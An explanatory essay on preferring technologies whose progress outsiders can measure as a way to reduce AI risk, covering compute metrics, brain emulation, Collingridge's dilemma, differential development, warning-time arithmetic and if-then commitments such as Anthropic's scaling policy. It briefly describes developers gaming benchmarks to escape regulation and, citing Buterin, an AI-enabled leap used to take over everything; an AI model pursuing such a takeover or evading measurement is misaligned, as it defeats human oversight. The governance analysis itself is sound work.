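# Preferring technologies with measurable progress as a safety strategy

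## What does it mean to favour a technology because its progress can be measured?

Preferring technologies with measurable progress is a proposed strategy for reducing the dangers of powerful new technologies. People outside a project can follow the progress of some technologies, while others may arrive with little notice. Proponents argue that when several routes lead to the same ability, governments and developers should favour one they can follow, because they will then have longer to prepare. Most of the discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and the possibility of machines that match or exceed human thinking.

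Imagine two projects that both aim to build a machine able to do a person's intellectual work. The first must scan a whole human brain, which has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres. When the team has scanned 130,000 cubic millimetres, it has done a tenth of the scanning, and anyone who knows how fast the microscopes work can estimate when they will finish. In the second project, a programmer is looking for an algorithm. She has tried four hundred and none works. Nobody can tell whether the next attempt will succeed or whether the idea she needs is thirty years away, because a program that lacks one essential idea may perform no better than one that lacks ten.

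Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew much the same contrast in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They considered copying a brain into software a huge engineering problem with a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". Real projects don't differ as neatly as the imaginary pair, because copying a brain takes more than scanning, and AI now depends on enormous quantities of hardware that people can count.

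### Brain emulation and present-day AI

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, built from a scan, that reproduces the brain's functions. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Bostrom (2014) describes the steps in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons in the images. Programmers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

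*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, and calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

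Developers of present-day AI instead start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and a training procedure adjusts the values to reduce its errors. In one later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the network attempts tasks, and the procedure adjusts the values to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

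*Training compute* is the total arithmetic that all this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Ten thousand of them would perform 1.9 × 10²⁴ in the same time. Even this simple count needs a convention about which stages of training to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, while a recital in the European Union's AI Act includes later stages too.

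AI of this kind needs both machines and ideas, and the two can advance separately. Suppose that chips accumulate for ten years while some essential idea is missing. Whoever finds the idea can then use the accumulated chips at once. Such a stock of computing power is called a *hardware overhang*. If the new program needs a thousand chips and its owner can get a million, one copy can become a thousand copies almost overnight. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of a book by Bostrom, an overhang gives people less opportunity to respond and less chance of limiting how much hardware the AI can reach. It also improves the odds of success for small projects, which may care less about safety. An overhang makes progress harder to measure too, because the chip count would have risen through all ten years without indicating when the idea would come.

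### Four tests for a measure

A *legible progress metric* is a number that outsiders can check and that shows how close a technology is to a consequential ability. A number must meet four criteria to qualify.

1. **Outsiders can observe it.** A regulator or a foreign government must be able to get the number without simply taking the developer's word. The talent of a research team does badly here. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that talent is difficult to quantify, and that substitutes such as citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers.
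2. **It moves before the dangerous ability arrives.** How many people use an AI model has a large bearing on how much harm a fault could do, but, as Heim and Koessler point out, nobody has that figure before release.
3. **People know how it relates to the ability.** Someone has to be able to say, at least roughly, what a given value implies. Anyone can count published AI papers, and the count may well rise ahead of new abilities, but nobody knows how many papers add up to a dangerous system.
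4. **It is costly to fake.** Faking includes lying about the number and also moving the number while leaving the ability where it was. A developer might, in Heim and Koessler's example, adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to escape regulation without making the model much less capable. Cutting training compute while keeping the same methods does make the model weaker.

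Heim and Koessler were choosing a trigger for regulation, which is a narrower task than giving warning. Still, they recommend training compute for six features, four of which correspond closely to these tests: outside parties can verify it, developers can estimate it before training starts, it tracks risk, and it is hard to circumvent. The other two are that it is easy to calculate and that it rises with a developer's spending, so rules based on it mostly don't affect small firms.

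The relation between the number and the ability is usually the weak point. For example, Heim and Koessler describe how training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with what the model can do, which in turn correlates with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

Brain scanning has a similar problem. The fraction of a brain that has been scanned shows how close an emulation is only if scanning is the last step to be finished. If the scan is complete but the neuron models still fail, the measure will be at 100 per cent without a working emulation. A good measure therefore has to track whichever step will finish last, and people may not know in advance which one that is. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series of reading notes, credits Bostrom with the point that the order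 in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature affects how much warning people get. Zanichelli and colleagues report that their field also lacks standard criteria for evaluating an emulation.

The tests can also conflict. Heim and Koessler observe that the easier a metric is to measure, the worse it often is as a guide to risk. A regulator would most like a direct estimate of the risk, which is about the hardest number to get. Heim and Koessler propose using an easy measure as a first filter and running more demanding tests only on the models it picks out. Legibility is then a matter of degree, and a technology may need two or three imperfect metrics where no single one is good enough.

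### Progress, understanding and compliance

"Legible" here means that people can measure a technology's progress, not that they can understand how it works. A technology can have either property without the other.

Emulation is the clearest case of progress without understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could emulate a brain from a database of its low-level details and the local rules for how its state changes from moment to moment, without any insight into how the parts produce intelligence. A project could therefore report its progress accurately for decades and finish with a mind that nobody understands. Present-day AI is in a comparable position, because a developer can count the operations in a training run, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

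A route to AI can also offer understanding but little warning. Bostrom preferred a mathematical, first-principles route over imitating the brain or relying on brute computing force, because programmers would be more likely to understand what they were building. But a route that depends on mathematical insight would probably give little warning before it succeeded, as with the programmer on attempt 401. Someone who wants both warning and understanding may find that the best route for one is a poor route for the other.

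Measuring progress is also different from verifying compliance, which means establishing that someone has obeyed a rule. A good count of the relevant equipment may not be enough to show this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that most data centres are probably easy to find on satellite imagery, but that finding the building does not identify the AI models inside it. The owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns, and separate AI work from everything else that runs there. An inspector might know a country's stock of chips quite accurately and still be unable to tell whether a company there had kept to a limit on training. Conversely, it is easy to check whether developers have obeyed a law requiring them to publish a safety plan, but this does not show how close any of them is to a dangerous ability.

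### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the strategy is for governments and funders to put money and talent behind a technology whose progress they can track and, if necessary, hold back a rival that is harder to track. This is one version of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive.

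The usual example is promoting brain emulation over AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the case for this was stronger if one doubts that humans can solve the control problem (how to keep a machine safe when it is far more intelligent than its makers), and weaker if one fears that emulation research would spill over into a crude brain-inspired AI or that AI would bring a second upheaval after emulation. A more recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, still treats the question as open, asking whether emulations could reduce the risks of the first move to human-level AI and beyond.

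The weak form keeps the current technology and tries to make its progress more measurable. For example, Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use the results to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, he disclosed more about OpenAI's pretraining progress, while conceding that this gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

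The strong form works only if a rival route could realistically arrive first and would not turn out worse for reasons unrelated to measurement. The weak form requires far less, mainly that the people already building the technology cooperate or are legally compelled to. But it does not make the technology itself safer, so its value depends entirely on what people do with the warning.

### The argument in steps

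Early warning is attractive because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers risk imposing useless or harmful measures if they act early, and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A metric that rises well before the danger does would make that choice easier. The argument can be set out as the following series of premises.

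1. Some routes to a powerful ability have, or could have, a measure that passes the four tests, and other routes do not.
2. Such a measure lengthens *warning time*, the interval between a recognised signal that an ability is coming and its arrival.
3. The added time is enough to matter when set against *response time*, the interval that a government or developer needs to act on a signal.
4. People who receive the signal do act on it, and their action helps.
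5. The measure keeps its meaning after people start to rely on it. Developers do not shift their effort to things it leaves out, and rivals do not speed up because they can see each other's numbers.
6. For the strong form: someone can change which route arrives first, and the measurable route is not more dangerous in other ways. For the weak form: someone can make the present route more measurable at a tolerable cost.
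7. Therefore governments and developers reduce risk by favouring the measurable route, or by making the present route more measurable.

The argument depends on every premise, though a weaker conclusion could still follow if some hold only in part. Past technologies can help settle whether measuring progress gives useful warning, since governments have counted weapons and engineers have tracked civilian inventions for decades.

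How people will respond to a signal is harder to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends indicators that decision-makers can observe and act on, such as the share of AI research done by AI systems. But it advises against treating them as trip wires that set off a fixed response, and says they are useful for structuring continuous assessment. This is sensible if the indicators are rough, but it means a signal would start a deliberation, which would use up some of the warning time.

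People may also see an ability coming without being able to stop it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties that make it feasible to govern AI hardware. Two concern measurement, because people can detect the hardware and quantify it. The other two concern control, because owners can exclude users from the chips and a small number of firms dominate the supply chain. If a technology were easy to measure but impossible to withhold, a government could prepare for its arrival, for instance by securing computer networks, but could not prevent it.

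A reader could accept all of this and still reject the strong form. Money, curiosity and competition between states already push technologies forward in some order, and perhaps nobody can change that order.

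## Where does the argument come from, and can anyone choose the path?

The argument grew out of an older worry that societies learn how a technology affects them only once it has become very hard to change. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of this worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge thought that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. People can rarely do both at once. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see these problems, change was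 slow and expensive.

Collingridge blamed the difficulty of changing an established technology on what he called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political obstacle, since an established technology has groups with an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge had no faith in better forecasting. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and then correct at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, whereas a system of many small units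 leaves more options open.

Collingridge wanted *errors* to show early, which is different from wanting *progress* to show early. A technology that arrived without warning could still meet his standard if people noticed the harm soon and could undo it. That is reasonable if the first mistakes are small. But if the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe, people need a warning before the technology arrives, which his advice does not provide.

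His advice often points away from technologies with measurable progress, because the long lead times, large units and specialised plants he advises against are what allow outsiders to follow a project. Anyone can see a nuclear power station being built years before it produces electricity, but correcting a mistake in its design is very expensive. A programmer can change a small piece of software in an afternoon, and outsiders may never know the software exists.

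Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's advice requires predictions that Collingridge had ruled out. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. But in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, because people had neither the foresight nor the instruments. Croy responds by treating prediction as a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of a car. When people know very little, Croy recommends that they pursue several routes, including some that are easy to correct.

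Measurement can still help somewhat, since a good metric is one source of partial knowledge. However, a metric of progress helps people predict when an ability will arrive and may be of little use in predicting its effects. Someone in 1908 with perfect figures for car production might have predicted the number of cars on the road in 1930 without foreseeing leaded petrol.

### Changing the order of arrival

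Bostrom shifted attention from the design of one technology to the order in which several arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, in which governments should, for example, promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

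The 2002 essay sorts technologies by their effect on risk and does not list measurability as a reason to favour one. Measurability matters only indirectly, through enforcement. Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult at least for technologies that "do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants", which implies that inspectors have a better chance when there is something large or rare to look for. The essay also includes an early form of the later debate about routes. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but allowed for an exception if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading (brain emulation) rather than AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

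Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea from technologies to knowledge in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which scientific and philosophical work on making AI safe outpaces work on making it capable. Their reason was again the effect on risk. Progress in this safety work is very hard to measure, because nobody knows how many theorems or arguments remain before the problem is solved.

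Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closest to treating measurability as an advantage in its own right. Bostrom compared five routes to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological improvement of human thinking, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He expected emulation to give clearer advance signs than AI because it relies less on theoretical insight. He was also more confident that emulation would not arrive soon, since several of the technologies it needed did not exist. Genetic selection has a built-in delay because the children have to grow up. But clear advance signs were only one of several considerations, and he weighed them against dangers such as emulation research spilling over into brain-inspired AI.

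Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a general tool for governments, research funders and companies. (They published a later version in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.) They recommend looking for ways to advance three kinds of technology ahead of a dangerous one. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on the same work, gives examples of each:

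- A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous one, as when engineers fit nuclear weapons with code locks.
- A *defensive technology* reduces the damage without changing the underlying technology. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags here.
- A *substitute technology* does the same job at less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

A measurable route to machine intelligence would be a substitute, if being able to follow its progress really does make it less risky.

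Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is of practical use only if people can anticipate a technology's impacts and change its timing relative to other technologies. They consider both "sometimes viable". Measurement is useful here because it helps with anticipation, not as a goal in itself. Sandberg thinks anticipation is easier when improvement is incremental, because people can extend a smooth trend and estimate how misuse will grow with it. For instance, people can foresee from the falling cost of DNA sequencing that keeping their genomes private will become nearly impossible.

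Tracking a trend does not help when nobody realises what a discovery could be used for. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg recounts, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version he calls d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Better indoor air and open-source vaccines qualify. Measurability is not one of his criteria. He criticises a proposed Californian law for relying on one measure, the cost of training a model, which he considers "overfitted to the present-day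 situation".

Buterin does worry about sudden jumps, though. In an interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes the worst case as a "step function", in which whoever first finds a great leap, perhaps an algorithmic improvement, immediately uses it to take over everything. He doubts that competitors would stay close to one another in such a world. Gradual progress appeals to him because it preserves a balance of power, with easier measurement as a by-product.

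### Will everything feasible get built?

All of these proposals except Collingridge's assume that someone can change the order in which technologies arrive. The usual challenge to this assumption is Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*, which Sandberg quotes. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

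One reason to believe the conjecture is that if a technology is profitable, someone will want to build it even if others hold back. Buterin calls a policy of not advancing "unstable" because whoever cheats most gets ahead. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought competition also narrows what people try, because rivals can become so sure of one technology's future that they stop exploring alternatives and compete only to improve that one.

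Another reason is the number of people who could act. Suppose several well-meaning laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If *n* laboratories decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for ten laboratories and 92 per cent for fifty. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

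The standard reply is that safety often depends on when people build something, while the conjecture only concerns whether they will. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Even small changes in timing can matter. If a dangerous technology is due in year 20 and a defence against it in year 22, delaying the first by eighteen months and speeding up the second by a year would put the defence six months ahead, even though both still get built.

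The dynamic behind the unilateralist's curse can also help beneficial projects go ahead. If forty-nine of fifty funders wrongly turn down a new vaccine, the fiftieth can still pay for it.

I find this reply convincing for vaccines and much less so for competing routes to AI.

A vaccine is useful even if it arrives somewhat later than the pathogen, but a substitute route has to reach the same ability before the route it replaces. Whether that is possible depends on the size of the gap between them. If emulation would otherwise arrive thirty years after human-level AI, moving each by three years would still leave AI first.

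Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought its goal forward by a decade or more. But he considers them poor models, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was motivated by an arms race.

### Favouring a substitute: solar power

Solar power is a better model, and Sandbrink and colleagues introduce their approach with the example of low-emission energy. Solar power's backers explicitly intended it to replace fossil fuels. At first they may have worried mainly that fossil fuels would run out, and later about pollution and climate change. Early research was expensive and solar electricity could not compete on price, but support continued long enough to make it competitive.

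Sandberg describes how sales of a technology can lower its price. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings it is about 11 per cent of the original (0.8¹⁰). Each purchase makes later modules slightly cheaper, which attracts more buyers. Research grants can start this process, and governments can keep it going by buying early units, or paying others to buy them, until ordinary customers take over.

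So people can deliberately favour a technology and make it competitive with a profitable incumbent. Nothing in Sandberg's account suggests that they chose solar power because its progress was easy to measure. But the price curve became useful later, when forecasts based on it pointed to massive savings from a rapid energy transition.

Solar power differs from a choice between routes to AI in two important ways. Solar panels were useful at every stage of their development, whereas a project with nothing to sell until it is finished cannot fund itself through sales to early customers. Solar power also did not need to come first. A panel installed today can replace coal power despite coal's head start of more than a century, but an emulation completed after superintelligent AI arrives would be too late to spare anyone that transition.

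### Holding a rival back

If promotion is not enough, governments would have to slow the less measurable route. Sandberg reviewed past restrictions and found that none was completely effective, but that bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The US government largely failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s because algorithms and code are easy to move.

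Withdrawing funding is a milder option. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders continued to support the research, and some states put up money to keep researchers from moving abroad.

Norms and treaties can sometimes stop a technology before anyone uses it. In 1995, when production appeared imminent, states agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first advance ban on a weapon since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. States have largely supported it, though Sandberg notes that interest in these weapons seems low and that developers have since made lasers that dazzle people instead. Restraint would be much harder to achieve for AI, which Sandberg calls immensely desirable.

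Buterin prefers legal liability, partly because it does not depend on any particular method of building AI. He would consider holding users, deployers and developers responsible for damage, and even the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give those owners a reason to secure it. Liability would encourage caution in general, but it would favour technologies with measurable progress only if courts or insurers treated projects whose progress nobody can track as more negligent.

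In his notes on Buterin's first d/acc essay, the researcher Michael Nielsen observes that Buterin doesn't specify how to change the market, though he accepts that profit alone will not steer investment well. Nielsen mentions a carbon price as a comparison, which shows why measurement could matter for steering as well as for warning. A government can tax carbon because it can count tonnes of it, but AI risk has no comparable unit.

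If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. He regards this as a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

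Buterin's proposal works only because large AI projects need hardware that governments can count and control. This is a problem for the strong form of the strategy, which may require holding back the route that is harder to track. A route that needs only a few programmers and ordinary computers would give the least warning and be the hardest to restrain.

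## How much warning does a good measure give?

An accurate, public measure of progress toward a dangerous ability, such as the training compute of the largest AI models, may still give a government too little time to act. The amount of warning depends on how fast the measure rises, the level at which people set the alarm, and whether the level that is dangerous stays the same.

### A simple model

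Let the measure grow at a continuous rate *g*, and let officials set an alarm at level *A*. At the moment the measure reaches *A*, the dangerous ability requires a higher level, *M*. Researchers keep finding better methods, however, and these lower the requirement at a continuous rate *a*. After *t* years the measure stands at *A*e^(*gt*) and the requirement at *M*e^(−*at*). The ability arrives when the two are equal, and solving for *t* gives the warning time:

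**warning time = ln(*M*/*A*) / (*g* + *a*)**

The two rates add up because the gap closes from both sides.

Suppose a measure grows 4.5-fold a year (*g* = ln 4.5, or about 1.50) and the alarm is set at a tenth of *M*. If methods never improve, the warning is 2.30 / 1.50, or about 1.5 years. If methods improve threefold a year (*a* = ln 3, or about 1.10), the warning drops to 2.30 / 2.60, or about 0.9 years.

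Both rates are illustrative, and researchers find the rate of improvement in methods especially hard to estimate. The growth rate for compute is at least realistic. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in training compute for the leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. If methods still improve threefold a year, growth rates within that interval give between about nine and a half and eleven months of warning.

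Uncertainty about *M* matters far more. Suppose *M* could be ten times lower or higher than the best guess. At the low end, *M* equals *A*, so the ability arrives just as the alarm sounds. At the high end, the warning is about 1.8 years. Even with an exact measurement, an official would not know where in this range the warning would fall.

The model also assumes that methods improve smoothly. If a discovery just after the alarm suddenly cut the requirement threefold, the warning would shrink from ten and a half months to five and a half. A tenfold cut would eliminate the warning. This is another case of hardware overhang, since the chips would already be in place when the discovery was made.

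### How long does a response take?

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow a response can be. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later, and enforcement started on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The last main provisions are not due to apply until August 2028. Lawmakers chose part of this delay to give companies time to adjust, but the law still took more than three years to enter into force.

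Amending a law can be much faster. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025 and the final text was adopted on 29 June 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal. The most consequential change postponed duties, and postponing duties probably meets less resistance than imposing them, but the package also contained new prohibitions.

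At the illustrative rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of 13.5 a year (4.5 × 3), so the time needed to respond determines how large the gap must still be when the alarm goes off.

| Time needed to respond | How far below *M* the alarm must sit |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2-fold |
| 8 months (the AI Act amendment) | 6-fold |
| 1 year | 14-fold |
| 2 years | 180-fold |
| 5.3 years (the AI Act, proposal to enforcement) | about 930,000-fold |

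An alarm set almost a millionfold below the danger point would not be sensible, because it would go off for systems that hardly anyone considered dangerous. It is far more practical to speed up the response, for instance by passing a law beforehand that a regulator can activate later.

Governments can also look for signs that appear before the measure changes, such as the construction of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. If a training run needs a new one, an observer who notices the construction site gets up to two years' extra notice, but there is no such notice if the developer trains in existing buildings.

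A response can delay the ability, though by less than one might hope. If a government froze training compute on the day the alarm sounded, *g* would fall to zero, but better methods would keep lowering the requirement. The ability would then arrive after 2.1 years instead of 0.9, or somewhat later if the freeze also slowed research into methods.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Here, a missed alarm means that the ability arrives before the alarm sounds, or too soon afterwards for anyone to respond. A false alarm is one that sounds when the ability is still far away or isn't coming at all.

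Setting the alarm earlier reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Suppose *M* lies between *A* and 100*A*, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and a regulator needs one year to respond. At the illustrative rates, the alarm has a 57 per cent chance of coming too late. If the regulator sets it ten times lower, that chance falls to about 7 per cent, but the chance that more than two years will pass after the alarm without the dangerous ability appearing rises to 37 per cent, from zero at the original setting.

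Two years is a long time to keep expensive precautions going while critics point out that nothing has happened. People may also take the next alarm less seriously. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory for fire alarms so many times in quick succession that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned about fire. A false alarm that halts an AI project could do more harm than a few minutes spent standing outside, because the company could lose its lead.

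The regulator can reduce both kinds of error only by learning more about *M*. One way is to respond to an early alarm from a simple test by investigating further, instead of starting the full response. The AI company Anthropic (2023) took this approach in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, and planned to run simple tests first and harder ones only if the simple tests showed warning signs.

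Anthropic's protocol also left a margin. The company tracked *effective compute*, roughly the compute a model would have needed without recent improvements in method, which grows at *g* + *a* in the terms used here. It aimed to have its tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute that would cause real concern, and to run them at every fourfold increase. At the illustrative rates, a sixfold margin lasts about eight months. In the worst case, a model would pass the trigger point just after one check and have almost four times as much effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5, or about eight weeks. The company also planned checks every three months for improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which might catch some of these cases sooner. Eight weeks is far too short for a legislature to act, but it may be plenty for a company that only has to stop its own training run.

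The policy also covered false or late alarms. If a test proved too cautious, staff would design a new one and update the policy before training resumed. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the next set of safeguards was ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down access to it, and senior executives would decide whether to delete it.

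### Do people act on a signal?

Warning time starts when people recognise the signal, which may be after the measure reaches *A*, the starting point used so far. People can look at the same number without agreeing that it calls for action. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that they will not agree on the need to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, until it is too late.

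Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. People in groups try to look calm while checking how others react, so everyone sees other people looking calm.

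He argues that a fire alarm fixes this, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks AI will produce many warning signs but no alarm, because people will be able to explain away each sign. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned mostly that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence. Experts are little help because they tend to judge how far off something is by how hard it feels with their current tools. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

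The flight example only partly counts against measurable technologies. Wright had no number that showed how close he was, so his mistake is also what one would expect when nobody can track progress. Chess is a harder case for the strategy. Anyone could follow how well chess programs played, but people had misjudged what winning would imply about general intelligence, which in the model means they were wrong about *M*.

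Later events fit Yudkowsky's view fairly well. He wrote that some leading scientists would accept AGI as imminent once an AI seemed smart in conversation, and he thought such an AI would already be an AGI. AIs that seemed smart in conversation did appear, and people argued about what that meant. In a comment beneath the essay, a later reader says ChatGPT fits the description and asks whether it therefore counts as an AGI.

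Grace doubts that people need this kind of alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm sat waiting for instructions, then left readily when someone in a vest told them to. She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who have had little other sign of a fire, for instance because they are asleep. Alarms also give people an impersonal reason to give for leaving, and she thinks authority plays a big part. A student who leaves when the bell rings is merely following a university rule that everyone must leave, made long ago by people who weren't standing in smoke and had no reason to worry about looking frightened.

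She also points out that people have acted on serious risks without one unmistakable signal. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition, until it led to the Asilomar conference. Several countries banned ozone-depleting chemicals after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which followed earlier work by smaller groups. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, finds the evidence for such early coordination remarkably slim and cites COVID-19, the *Challenger* disaster and Chernobyl as counterexamples.

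Grace's cases show that an unmistakable signal isn't always necessary, but not that gradual persuasion is quick. If concern takes several years to spread and the measure gives ten months' warning, people have to do most of the persuading before the warning comes.

### Deciding in advance

The obvious way to make a warning prompt action is to agree on the response beforehand. An early reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. A somewhat arbitrary advance in AI might therefore serve as an alarm if people had trained themselves to act on it.

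Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments for AI companies, sets out their general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, the ability is guiding a malicious person without deep expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests setting that chance at more than 10 per cent for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months.

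People can sign such a commitment without agreeing about when the ability will arrive. Those who expect it next year can sign because the protections will come soon, and those who think it will never arrive can sign because they will have to do little more than the testing. That answers much of Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns people who cannot agree that AGI is near. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes a similar proposal by a group of academics, a blueprint for governments that matches possible conditions to policy responses in advance.

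People still have to agree on whether the condition has been met, and Anthropic's experience shows that this can be hard. Anthropic (2026) reports that its commitment pushed it to build stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025 as a precaution, when it could not tell whether models had definitely crossed a threshold. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

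A commitment also has to hold when it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to back those promises eventually. He also discussed escape clauses that would release a developer if a less careful rival were about to overtake it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Firstpost reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Precommitment had worked when the safeguards were manageable, but Anthropic withdrew the more demanding promise before having to keep it.

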